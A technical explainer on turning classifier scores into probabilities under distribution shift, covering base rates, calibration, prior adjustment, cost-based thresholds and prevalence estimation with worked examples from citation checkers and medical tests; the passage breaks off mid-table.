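# Combining classifier outputs with independent evidence under distribution shift

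## Classifiers, base rates and distribution shift

A classifier is a model that assigns a case to a category, such as an email to spam, a heart trace to disease, or a survey respondent to likely voter. Its developers measure its error rates on cases whose true category they know, and users rely on those rates, which hold only under similar conditions. Elsewhere the category may be rarer, its members may look different, or people may have changed what they count as a member. Distribution shift is any such difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is applied to. Careful forecasters, pollsters and doctors therefore treat the classifier's output as one piece of evidence among several. They correct it for the new population, give it less weight, and combine it with evidence whose errors have different causes.

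Checkers for fake citations show how large the effect can be. Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and scientific conferences have begun to screen submissions for such references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested thirteen checkers on 1,119 references, 54% of them fake. One checker was Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7, asked only for a verdict on each reference. It caught 90.6% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the genuine references. At those rates, about 87% of its flags in the test set were right.

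Kim and colleagues take 2%, rather than half, as a realistic share of fake references, though they concede that published audits give only a loose estimate. Out of 10,000 references, 200 would then be fake and 9,800 genuine. The checker would flag 181 of the fakes and 1,509 of the genuine ones, so only 10.7% of its flags would be right, even though the checker is the same in both calculations. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) had this problem in practice. Its own reference checker had a "significant false positive rate" and would, for example, flag a paper whose non-English title the authors had translated. At least three people looked at every submission with flagged references.

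### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most classifiers output a score, usually between 0 and 1, and someone picks a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The score is not necessarily a probability. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) note in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that most existing classifiers, including deep neural networks, give scores that do not match real frequencies and are often too confident.

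Once someone has set a threshold, four counts describe the result. For the 10,000 references they are:

| | Fake (200) | Genuine (9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 181 | 1,509 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 8,291 |

Sensitivity (also called recall, true positive rate or detection rate in machine-learning papers) is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 181 of 200. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it doesn't flag, here 8,291 of 9,800, or 84.6%. The false positive rate is the remaining 15.4%. Each of these rates is calculated within one column, so adding more genuine references doesn't change them. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, uses both columns, so it changes with the base rate (or prevalence), which is the share of the population that belongs to the category.

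A precision figure is close to meaningless without the base rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tests a detector that searches stock-index futures prices for the moments of official economic announcements. The detector ran on three pools of candidate dates, in which the share of true events was 100%, 82% and 10%. False alarms are impossible in the first pool, so even a broken detector would have perfect precision.

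### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a claim before a given piece of evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. If an analyst knows nothing else about a case, the base rate serves as the prior. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a flag from a classifier,

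$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Then

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

A flag from Opus 4.7 has a likelihood ratio of 0.906/0.154, or 5.9. In the test set, the prior odds of a fake are 54.2/45.8, or about 1.18. Multiplying by 5.9 gives posterior odds of 7.0, or a probability of 87%. With the same likelihood ratio but a 2% base rate, the prior odds are 0.020, the posterior odds are 0.12 and the probability is 10.7%.

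The absence of a flag is evidence too, with a likelihood ratio of (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026), in *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, work through the ratios for both results of an algorithm that checks a normal heart trace for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that comes and goes. Its sensitivity is 79% and its specificity 79.5%, so the ratios are 3.85 for a positive result and 0.26 for a negative one. In the original study population, where 8.4% had the condition, the probability of having it after a positive result is 26%. Among 50-year-olds, with a prevalence near 0.5%, the probability is 1.9% after a positive result and 0.13% after a negative one. Haverkamp and colleagues conclude that the test is much better at ruling the condition out than at confirming it. That is fair, although most of the reassurance a 50-year-old has after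 a negative result comes from the low prevalence.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Scores are calibrated if they agree with observed frequencies. In the standard example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain (repeated in Pavlovic, 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*). Checking this takes a group of forecasts, since a single day is either wet or dry. The usual tool is a reliability table, which groups forecasts by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its cases that turned out true. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other.

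Here are ten invented scores from a citation checker, each an estimate of the chance that a reference is fake:

| Scores in the group | Truly fake? | Average score | Share fake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 | no, no, no, no | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | no, no, yes | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | no, yes, yes | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The scores are too high in every group. Training the checker on a pool with many more fakes would produce this pattern, but chance could also produce it in a sample of ten.

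Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the table as the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes this version for yes/no forecasts; with more than two categories, the usual version compares the model's highest score with how often its top choice is correct. For the table, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.23, or 0.18. The result depends on the grouping. With ten groups, each a tenth wide and including its lower edge, the same forecasts would have an ECE of 0.29. A low ECE also doesn't show that a classifier can tell cases apart, which Pavlovic illustrates with pictures of cats and dogs. In the citation example, a checker that gave every reference a score of 0.3, the share of fakes among the ten, would have an ECE of zero but could not distinguish fake references from real ones.

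The Brier score avoids groups altogether. It is the average squared distance between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The ten forecasts score 0.143, and about half of that comes from the one genuine reference with a score of 0.85. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and always answering with the base rate $b$ scores $b(1-b)$, which is 0.21 here. The invented checker comfortably beats both constant answers even though its forecasts are consistently too high, so a low Brier score does not establish calibration. The Brier score does encourage honesty, because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability, as Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*.

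Brier scores from different populations are not comparable, because the population can affect the score more than the forecaster's accuracy does. Hoessly calculates that missing the true probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whereas a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens by 0.07 if the true risk goes from 0.1 to 0.2. If 2% of items are fake, someone who answers "2%" for every item scores about 0.02 without distinguishing fake items from real ones.

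A classifier can also have a low false positive rate and poor calibration, or the reverse. Of the language models that Kim and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false positive rate, 5.0%, but one of the worst expected calibration errors (ECE), 0.297. Opus 4.7 had three times the false positive rate but an ECE of 0.052. That ECE was measured on a test set in which more than half the references were fake. Scores that match the frequency of fakes in that set will be far too high where fakes are rare.

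### Three kinds of distribution shift

$X$ denotes the features of a case, meaning all the classifier's inputs, and $Y$ denotes its true category. $P(Y)$ gives the base rate of each category, $P(X \mid Y)$ is the distribution of features within each category, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability that a case with given features belongs to each category.

| | What changes | What stays fixed | What carries over |
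|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios |
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | The true probability for a given case |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$, in the usual definition | Nothing certain about how features relate to outcomes |

The standard example of label shift is a disease outbreak, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) uses. The disease produces the same symptoms as before, but more people have it, so a patient with a given set of symptoms is now more likely to be ill. A classifier trained before the outbreak will give that patient too low a score. Its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because each symptom is as common as before among the sick and among the healthy, so an analyst can correct the score by replacing the old prior odds with the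 new.

Covariate shift can occur when a hospital adopts a risk model from a clinic with younger patients. A 75-year-old with given readings has the same risk in both places, but the hospital sees more 75-year-olds. A model that got every patient's risk right would need no correction. Real models are more accurate for some patients than for others, and Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that average performance can fall well below the original test result if the errors are larger for the patients who are more common at the hospital. The hospital can estimate performance on its own patients by reweighting the old test cases to resemble its patient mix.

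Under concept shift, the relationship between features and outcomes changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. After such a change, an applicant with the same income and debts as last year's applicant has a different chance of repaying. A pollster's likely-voter model, which estimates which respondents will vote, has the same problem when people who give the same answers as in past elections turn out at a different rate. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship has changed in an unknown way. Reweighting old data cannot recover the new relationship, so the analyst needs new outcomes or evidence from another source.

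These categories can be hard to apply in practice. The same credit-scoring paper classifies a gradual rise in wages as covariate shift, because incomes change. But if prices rise as well, a given income no longer buys the same ability to repay, and that would be concept shift. The data can't always show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose a clinic's model flags twice as many patients this month as last. There may be an outbreak, in which case every patient's probability should go up, or the clinic may have seen more old people, in which case the individual probabilities should stay the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, in its setting, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Ulichney and Coston likewise list the covariate-shift assumption among those that an evaluator cannot test directly. *Factorizable joint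 shift revisited* (2026) holds that meaningful prediction in the new population is not feasible without an assumption, so someone who knows enough about the clinic has to choose one.

Real shifts are usually mixtures, and all three kinds affected the citation checkers. The drop in the share of fakes from 54% to 2% is label shift. Newer papers were also missing from many of the models' training data. On papers from 2024 and 2025, the false positive rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 41% to 76%, which violates label shift's assumption that $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. The model's likelihood ratio fell from 2.0 to about 1.3, so a flag raises a 2% prior to only roughly 2.5%. Finally, conferences disagree about whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counts as a fake. A conference with a stricter definition than the test set gives the same $X$ a different $Y$, and Kim and colleagues found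 that rescoring such cases changed which checker came first.

They also found that the false positive rate of Opus 4.7 rose from 7.2% to 15.4% between May and September 2026, on the same references with the same prompt. This fits none of the definitions of distribution shift, because the hosted model behind the name had changed while the population stayed the same.

Methods that assume one pure type of shift can therefore work poorly. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a comparison across American intensive-care units in which several state-of-the-art methods failed to improve predictions of hospital deaths at new sites. This is a reason to treat a correction as only a first step.

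### The steps an analyst goes through

1. Correct for the base rate. Estimate how common the category is in the new population and convert the score accordingly, on the assumption of label shift.
2. Test calibration on cases from the new population whose true category is known, even if there are only a few dozen of them.
3. Reduce the weight of the score to the extent that the test goes badly, or that no test was possible. In odds terms, this moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, where the evidence has no effect.
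4. Add independent evidence. A second likelihood ratio can multiply the first only if the two sources are conditionally independent: once the truth is known, an error in one tells nothing about an error in the other. Two citation checkers that search the same incomplete database do not qualify.
5. Add expert judgement about whatever the data cannot contain, such as a change in the rules last week.
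6. Have a person review the result before anyone acts on it, and record how the case turned out. Those records supply the known cases for the next calibration test.

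## Converting a score into evidence when the base rate differs

A calibrated score already includes the base rate of the data on which it was calibrated. Suppose a citation checker gives a reference a score of 0.95, and in a pool that is half fake, 95% of references with that score are fake. That 95% reflects both the evidence from the reference and the base rate of the pool. To use the score where fakes are rare, an analyst must divide out the old base rate before applying the new one. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, mention case-control studies as one setting where this problem arises. Researchers in these studies choose how many patients and healthy people to recruit, so the share of patients in the data may not match the share in any real clinic.

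### The rule for two categories

Let $s$ be the score, $\pi_0$ the share of true cases in the source data (the data on which the score is calibrated), and $\pi$ their share in the new population. Let $L$ be the score's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule for the source data is then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = L \times \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}.$$

Dividing the score odds by the source base-rate odds therefore gives $L$. Under label shift $L$ is the same in the new population. Multiplying it by the new base-rate odds gives

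$$\text{new odds} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent form of this result in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan points out that it relaxes the usual machine learning assumption that training and test cases come from the same population.

For a score of 0.95 from balanced data, the score odds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the source base-rate odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 19. At a base rate of 2% the prior odds are 1/49. The new odds are 19/49, or 0.39, which is a probability of 28%.

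Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that 19% of fake references and 1% of genuine ones get a score of 0.95. In a pool of 10,000 references, half of them fake, 950 fake and 50 genuine references get that score, so 95% of the references with that score are fake. If only 2% of the pool is fake, the same rates give 38 fake and 98 genuine references, so 28% (38 of 136) are fake.

At that base rate, a reference needs a score of 0.98 to be as likely fake as genuine. The correction doesn't change the order of the references, because it subtracts the same amount, about 3.9, from the log odds of every score.

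### The rule for several categories

With more than two categories, the analyst multiplies each category's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Sipka and colleagues derive this from Bayes' theorem too:

$$p_{\text{new}}(k \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(k \mid x)\,\pi_k^{\text{new}}/\pi_k^{\text{old}}}{\sum_j p_{\text{old}}(j \mid x)\,\pi_j^{\text{new}}/\pi_j^{\text{old}}}.$$

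*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives the example of a bank that routes customers' messages by topic. Complaints make up one in ten messages before a service outage and four in ten after it. The other numbers below are invented.

| | Complaint | Question | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| New share | 40% | 40% | 20% |
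| New share / old share | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Score for one message | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Score × ratio | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Divided by the total (1.50) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The same message, scored by the same model, was probably a question before the outage and is probably a complaint now. Gains in practice can be smaller than this example suggests. Sipka and colleagues applied the methods they had found best to two tasks with naturally uneven categories, and accuracy rose by 1.1% for images collected from the web and 3.4% for plant species.

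### Counting the base rate once

If new cases come from a population like the source data, the score is a posterior and can serve as the prior for the next piece of evidence. If the analyst has a separate prior, such as the base rate of a different population, they should convert the score to a likelihood ratio by dividing out the source data's base rate.

The order in which the evidence is applied does not change the result. Suppose a second, conditionally independent piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. Applied to the converted score of 28%, it raises the odds from 0.39 to 1.16, or a probability of 54%. Multiplying the odds for the 2% base rate by 3 and then by the classifier score's likelihood ratio of 19 also gives 1.16.

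With balanced data, the score odds equal the likelihood ratio because the base-rate odds are 1, so the two are easy to confuse. With other data, treating the score odds as a likelihood ratio can give absurd results. Suppose two conditionally independent checkers, both calibrated where 2% of references are fake, each give the same reference a score of 0.28. Multiplying their odds gives 0.15, or a 13% probability that the reference is fake, which is lower than either score alone even though both are well above the base rate. This calculation counts the low base rate twice. Dividing the base-rate odds out of one checker's odds before multiplying gives 88%.

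Leaving out the real base rate is probably the more common mistake, since developers often rebalance their training data to help a model learn a rare category. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) found that rebalancing did not improve how well logistic regression models ranked patients, but led them to strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. The overestimation was worse when the outcome was rarer.

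*Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* (2026) reports results for a group of patients, about 11.4% of whom had the disease. The researchers rebalanced the data with SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rare category. After rebalancing, the ECE of logistic regression rose from 0.018 to 0.179 and its Brier score rose from 0.076 to 0.130. This Brier score is worse than the roughly 0.10 that would result from giving every patient the same 11.4% risk.

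Dividing out the artificial base rate should repair much of this damage, but not all of it. The 2022 study also found a worse calibration slope, which describes how steeply the real risk rises with the predicted risk. The correction moves every case's log odds by the same amount, so it can't change the slope.

The blog post *model scores is a questionable concept* describes how its author avoided calling classifier outputs probabilities for years, because their average was far above the true share of positives, but later decided that they are probabilities with a badly wrong base rate. The later view seems right, and it explains why the error is often fixable.

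### What happens when the conditions fail

The rule requires a pure label shift, a known source base rate, and scores calibrated on the source data. The table shows its result for a score of 0.95 and a new base rate of 2%, along with the correct answer in some invented cases where one of these conditions fails.

| Situation | True likelihood ratio | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold, balanced source data | 19 | 28% |
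| Only 85% of source cases with this score are true | 5.7 | 10% |
| Non-cases get this score three times as often as before | 6.3 | 11% |
| True cases made up 20% of the source data, not half | 76 | 61% |
| True cases made up 80% of the source data, not half | 4.75 | 9% |

An analyst who assumed that everything was in order would answer 28% each time.

In the second row, the score was 10 percentage points too high in the source data, and the converted probability is 18 points too high. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the conversion leaves the error in log odds unchanged but can increase or decrease the error in probability. The error grows most for scores close to 1. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one point, but at a base rate of 2% they become 67% and 95%. A calibration test on balanced data would need very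 many cases to distinguish those two scores.

With several categories, the rule rescales every probability, so it needs what Zhang and colleagues call complete calibration, which concerns all the probabilities. Good confidence calibration, which concerns only the highest one, isn't enough. Suppose the bank's model gives a message 0.60 for question, 0.30 for payment and 0.10 for complaint, but the correct figures for payment and complaint are 0.10 and 0.30. A test of top scores would find nothing wrong, because 0.60 is correct. After the outage, however, the rule gives a 40% chance of a complaint when the correct figure is 72%.

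The label shift assumption fails in the third row. Similarly, when GPT-5.1 checked citations, its false positive rate nearly doubled on newer papers. Changing the base rates would not have revealed this, because the formula uses the likelihood ratio from the old data.

The last two rows depend on record-keeping. The base rate to divide out is that of the data used to calibrate the scores, which may not be the training data. If a developer trains a model on balanced data and recalibrates it on ordinary cases, its scores contain the ordinary base rate, and dividing out 50% would count that rate twice. The new base rate is usually also an estimate, from a labelled sample or from the classifier's own outputs.

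### Language models with no known base rate

Someone who asks a language model to sort messages or label news stories has no training set for the task, and so no $\pi_0$ to divide out. Iqbal and colleagues studied a substitute for $\pi_0$ using typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option the user supplies instead of writing text. One was Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, which its vendor describes as calibrated. Two others, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B, have public weights. For comparison, they also tested the base versions of these two models and conventional classifiers, including DeBERTa-v3-large, a smaller language model that they trained on each task.

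The substitute is an implicit prior, the average of the model's predicted probabilities over a set of development cases. Computing it requires no labels. If the scores were calibrated, this average would equal the true shares of the categories. Jev's implicit prior was sometimes far from the true shares. On sentences from financial news, it was 41.0% for "neutral", while 59.5% of the sentences were neutral.

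Iqbal and colleagues used five public datasets, covering requests to digital assistants (two sets), financial sentiment, hate speech and types of question. They resampled the test cases to imitate label shift, with 50 sets of category shares for the main tests, and specified 35 statistical tests before the final runs. Their correction is the expectation–maximisation (EM) method of Saerens and colleagues. It starts with the implicit prior as a guess at the new shares, rescales the scores with the multi-class rule, takes the average of the rescaled scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guess settles.

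The correction reduced Jev's ECE under shift by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where its scores had been worst. On the other three datasets the effect was not statistically significant.

Dividing out the true shares worked worse than dividing out the implicit prior. On financial sentiment, Jev's average ECE under shift was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 with the implicit prior and 0.172 with the true one. This is because the rule has to remove the base rate that the scores contain. Suppose a new batch of news has the same mix as the old one. Jev's average for "neutral" is again 41%, so using 41% as the reference correctly changes nothing. If the reference were the true share, 59.5%, Jev's bias would look like a drop in neutral news, and the method would lower probabilities that were already too low.

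Another method that needs no labels divides the model's scores by its output for an empty input, such as "N/A". For Jev on financial sentiment, this raised the ECE to 0.472.

The implicit prior still does little to correct poorly calibrated scores. On hate speech, it only reduced Jev's average ECE from 0.271 to 0.254. When Iqbal and colleagues first recalibrated the scores on labelled development cases and then applied EM, the ECE was 0.071. Most of the error did not come from the shift. Even without any shift, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to 45.5% of the hate-speech examples, and only 67.4% of those answers were right.

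Rounding also causes problems because Jev's interface returns only two decimals. A score of 0.99 can stand for anything from 0.985 to 0.995. That range hardly matters on a balanced yes/no question, but at a base rate of 2% it becomes 57% to 80%. On 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset, Jev gave the correct option a probability of exactly zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

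Jev was not much more fragile than the trained classifier. Its expected calibration error grew 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's on financial sentiment in the main test, but only 0.4 points more on average over 2,000 simulated shifts. However, resampling guarantees pure label shift, and Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their study an optimistic case for such corrections.

### Thresholds when base rates and costs change

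A probability becomes a decision through a threshold, and the best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of acting on a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a true case, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on a case with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is therefore better when

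$$p > c = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, the threshold is 50%. But Elkan notes that a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it much more than annoying a customer.

In their syphilis example, Flores and colleagues estimate that a missed infection is 10 to 100 times worse than an unnecessary treatment, and they use 30 as a representative value. At that ratio, a doctor should treat any patient whose probability of infection is above 1/31, or about 3.2%.

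Here $p$ is the probability after correction for the base rate. To find the equivalent threshold for the raw score, an analyst runs the correction backwards, multiplying the odds of $c$ by the source base-rate odds and dividing by the new ones. For scores from balanced data, the thresholds are:

| Prevalence in the new population | Equal costs | A missed case costs 30 times as much |
|---|---|---|
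| 50% | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 0.2% | 0.998 | 0.94 |

At a prevalence of 2%, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a probability of 28%. This is too low to act on if the costs are equal, but easily high enough with the syphilis costs.

A change in prevalence or costs requires only a new decision threshold, not a new model. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) states the rule that the likelihood ratio must exceed the cost ratio multiplied by the odds against the condition. With the syphilis costs and a prevalence of 2%, this threshold is 1/30 × 49, or 1.6. Elkan had already recommended training on the data as they are and then calculating decisions from the probabilities, rather than rebalancing the training data to imitate unequal costs.

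A threshold chosen on old data can fit a new population badly. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) therefore proposes a workflow that adjusts a trained classifier using an estimate of the prevalence in the setting where it will be used. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a benchmark study of pneumonia in children, researchers chose thresholds on validation data. Choosing them on the test labels, which is impossible in practice, would have raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by a further 0.083 on average.

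Averages can also hide large increases in error under individual shifts. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of each model's development cases, and measured the error rate among accepted answers. Jev's error rate on financial sentiment rose only from 20.5% to an average of 20.9% across 200 simulated shifts, but individual shifts raised its error rate on hate speech by as much as 22 percentage points.

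The new prevalence is often known only roughly. If it is between 0.2% and 10%, the right threshold for the syphilis example is between 0.23 and 0.94, and scores in that range have to be well calibrated. Miscalibration outside the range doesn't affect decisions as long as those scores stay on the correct side of it. Flores and colleagues propose judging models by their average performance over the range of plausible prevalences, spaced evenly in log odds so that very low prevalences get enough weight.

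## Estimating the base rate in the new population

The prior-adjustment formula requires the share of true cases in the new population, which is usually unknown. The share of cases that the classifier flags can be a very poor estimate of it. Suppose a checker for fake references, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, flags 800 of the 10,000 references submitted to a conference, or 8%. We would expect this result if only 353 of the references, or about 3.5%, were fake, because the checker would flag about 318 of those and 482 of the 9,647 genuine ones.

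This checker classifies 95% of references correctly. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, review research that uses predictions in place of data, such as causes of death predicted from caregivers' accounts. They warn that accurate predictions can still produce biased estimates and make the uncertainty look too small. Here, the flag rate is more than double the true share, and its usual 95% confidence interval, 7.5% to 8.5%, excludes the true share. The flag rate also understates differences between conferences. A conference with twice the share of fakes would have a flag rate of 11%, not 16%.

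### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, gave the standard correction for a yes/no test. Its inputs are the share of cases flagged in the new population, $p$, and the test's sensitivity and specificity, $Se$ and $Sp$, which usually come from an earlier study. Flags are either true cases caught or false alarms, so if $\pi$ is the true share,

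$$p = Se\,\pi + (1-Sp)(1-\pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the estimate:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

For the conference, this is 0.03/0.85, or 3.5%. The estimate depends heavily on the specificity, because nearly all the references are genuine and a small change in the false positive rate produces many flags:

| True specificity | Corrected share of fakes |
|---|---|
| 97% | 5.7% |
| 95% | 3.5% |
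| 93% | 1.2% |
| 91% | −1.2% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 3.5% to 4.0%.

A negative value, like the one in the last row, means the assumed error rates are incompatible with the observed flag rate, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. If the checker flags 8% of references, its specificity can't be below 92%, apart from sampling error.

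The error rates used to correct a prevalence estimate can be based on very little data. In one worked example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African survey tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 208/221 and its specificity at 31/32, which gives a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance (the square of the standard error) arises because specificity was measured on only 32 people. With no false positives among those 32, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with two it would have been below zero.

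The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that flags cases and non-cases equally often. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the inputs. For the citation checker, $J$ is 0.85, and a two-point error in specificity moves the estimate by 2.3 points. With a $J$ of 0.3, the same error would move the estimate by more than 6 points.

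Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in language models that grade other models' answers. A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a $J$ of 0.53 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on those from Gemma 3. Using one set of error rates for both models in biology led to a confident but false conclusion about which model was more accurate.

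Researchers often have to assume anyway that a classifier's error rates stay the same in the new population. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an AI classifier that judged whether 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The researchers measured the classifier's error rates on a set without any pairs of two human comments, then applied those rates to such pairs too. They describe the assumption that the rates carry over as plausible but untested.

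### Confusion-matrix inversion

With several categories, a single sensitivity and specificity are not enough. The analyst needs a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier assigns cases of each true category to each possible category. Every output category then gives one equation. For the conference there are two:

$$0.08 = 0.90\,\pi_{\text{fake}} + 0.05\,\pi_{\text{genuine}}$$

$$0.92 = 0.10\,\pi_{\text{fake}} + 0.95\,\pi_{\text{genuine}}$$

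The numbers on the left come from the classifier's decisions on the new data, and the coefficients come from labelled old data. Solving the equations gives 3.5% and 96.5%, the same result as the Rogan-Gladen correction. A classifier with ten categories gives ten equations with ten unknowns, which a computer solves by inverting the coefficient matrix.

Sipka and colleagues describe a version that Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018. It replaces each coefficient with the share of all old cases that have the corresponding combination of true category and decision. The solution is then the ratio of each category's new share to its old share, which the prior-adjustment formula uses. If half the old references were fake, the ratios are 0.07 for fake references and 1.93 for genuine ones. Lipton and colleagues treated the classifier as a black box and used such ratios as weights to retrain it.

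The method assumes label shift, so it fails if the classifier's error rates change. It also becomes unstable if the classifier can hardly tell two categories apart, because the equations for those categories are then nearly the same. Even when the assumption holds, chance differences between the two datasets can make some estimated shares negative, which Sipka and colleagues found to be common in practice. A simple fix is to set these to zero. Sipka and colleagues instead choose, from all sets of non-negative shares that add up to 1, the one that makes the observed decisions most probable. This also works when the matrix has no inverse.

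### The EM procedure, round by round

A flag discards information, because a reference that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one with a score of 0.99. The EM procedure of Saerens and colleagues, which Iqbal and colleagues applied to Jev, uses the scores instead. It needs only the scores of the new cases and the base rate built into them. Each round adjusts the scores to the current guess at the new base rate, and the average of the adjusted scores becomes the next guess. The procedure returns the final guess and a corrected probability for every case.

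For simplicity, suppose the citation checker gives only two scores, 0.947 for flagged references and 0.095 for the rest, both calibrated on data in which half the references were fake.

| Round | Guess | Probability if flagged | Probability if not flagged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 94.7% | 9.5% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 16.3% | 77.9% | 2.0% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 61.3% | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 52.3% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
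| 5 | 4.8% | 47.4% | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| … | | | | |
| Final | 3.5% | 39.7% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The guess falls because each average implies fewer fakes than the previous guess. After about fifteen rounds it settles at 3.5%, the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimate. With only two scores, EM has no information beyond the flags, but more detailed scores can improve the estimate.

Saerens and colleagues tested EM on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers from two categories. When the true share of one category was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and confusion-matrix inversion 18.1%. At a true share of 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods were biased towards the 50% base rate in the training data, but EM was less biased. At the 10% share, adjusting the scores with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achievable with the true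 shares. Saerens and colleagues also proposed a statistical test of whether the base rate has changed. In ten runs at each of nine base rates, the test detected every change and never reported one when the base rate was 50%.

EM relies on calibrated scores. Suppose the checker is overconfident and gives flagged references a score of 0.99 and the others 0.02. With the same 8% flagged, EM converges to 7.2%, twice the correct value. Confusion-matrix inversion would be unaffected because it uses measured error rates rather than the score values.

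Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show the same trade-off. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten categories and then changed the categories' shares drastically. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old shares, in thousandths, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, makes all of a model's scores more or less confident by a single factor. The bias-corrected version also adds a constant for each category, so it can correct scores that are too high for one category.

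| | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
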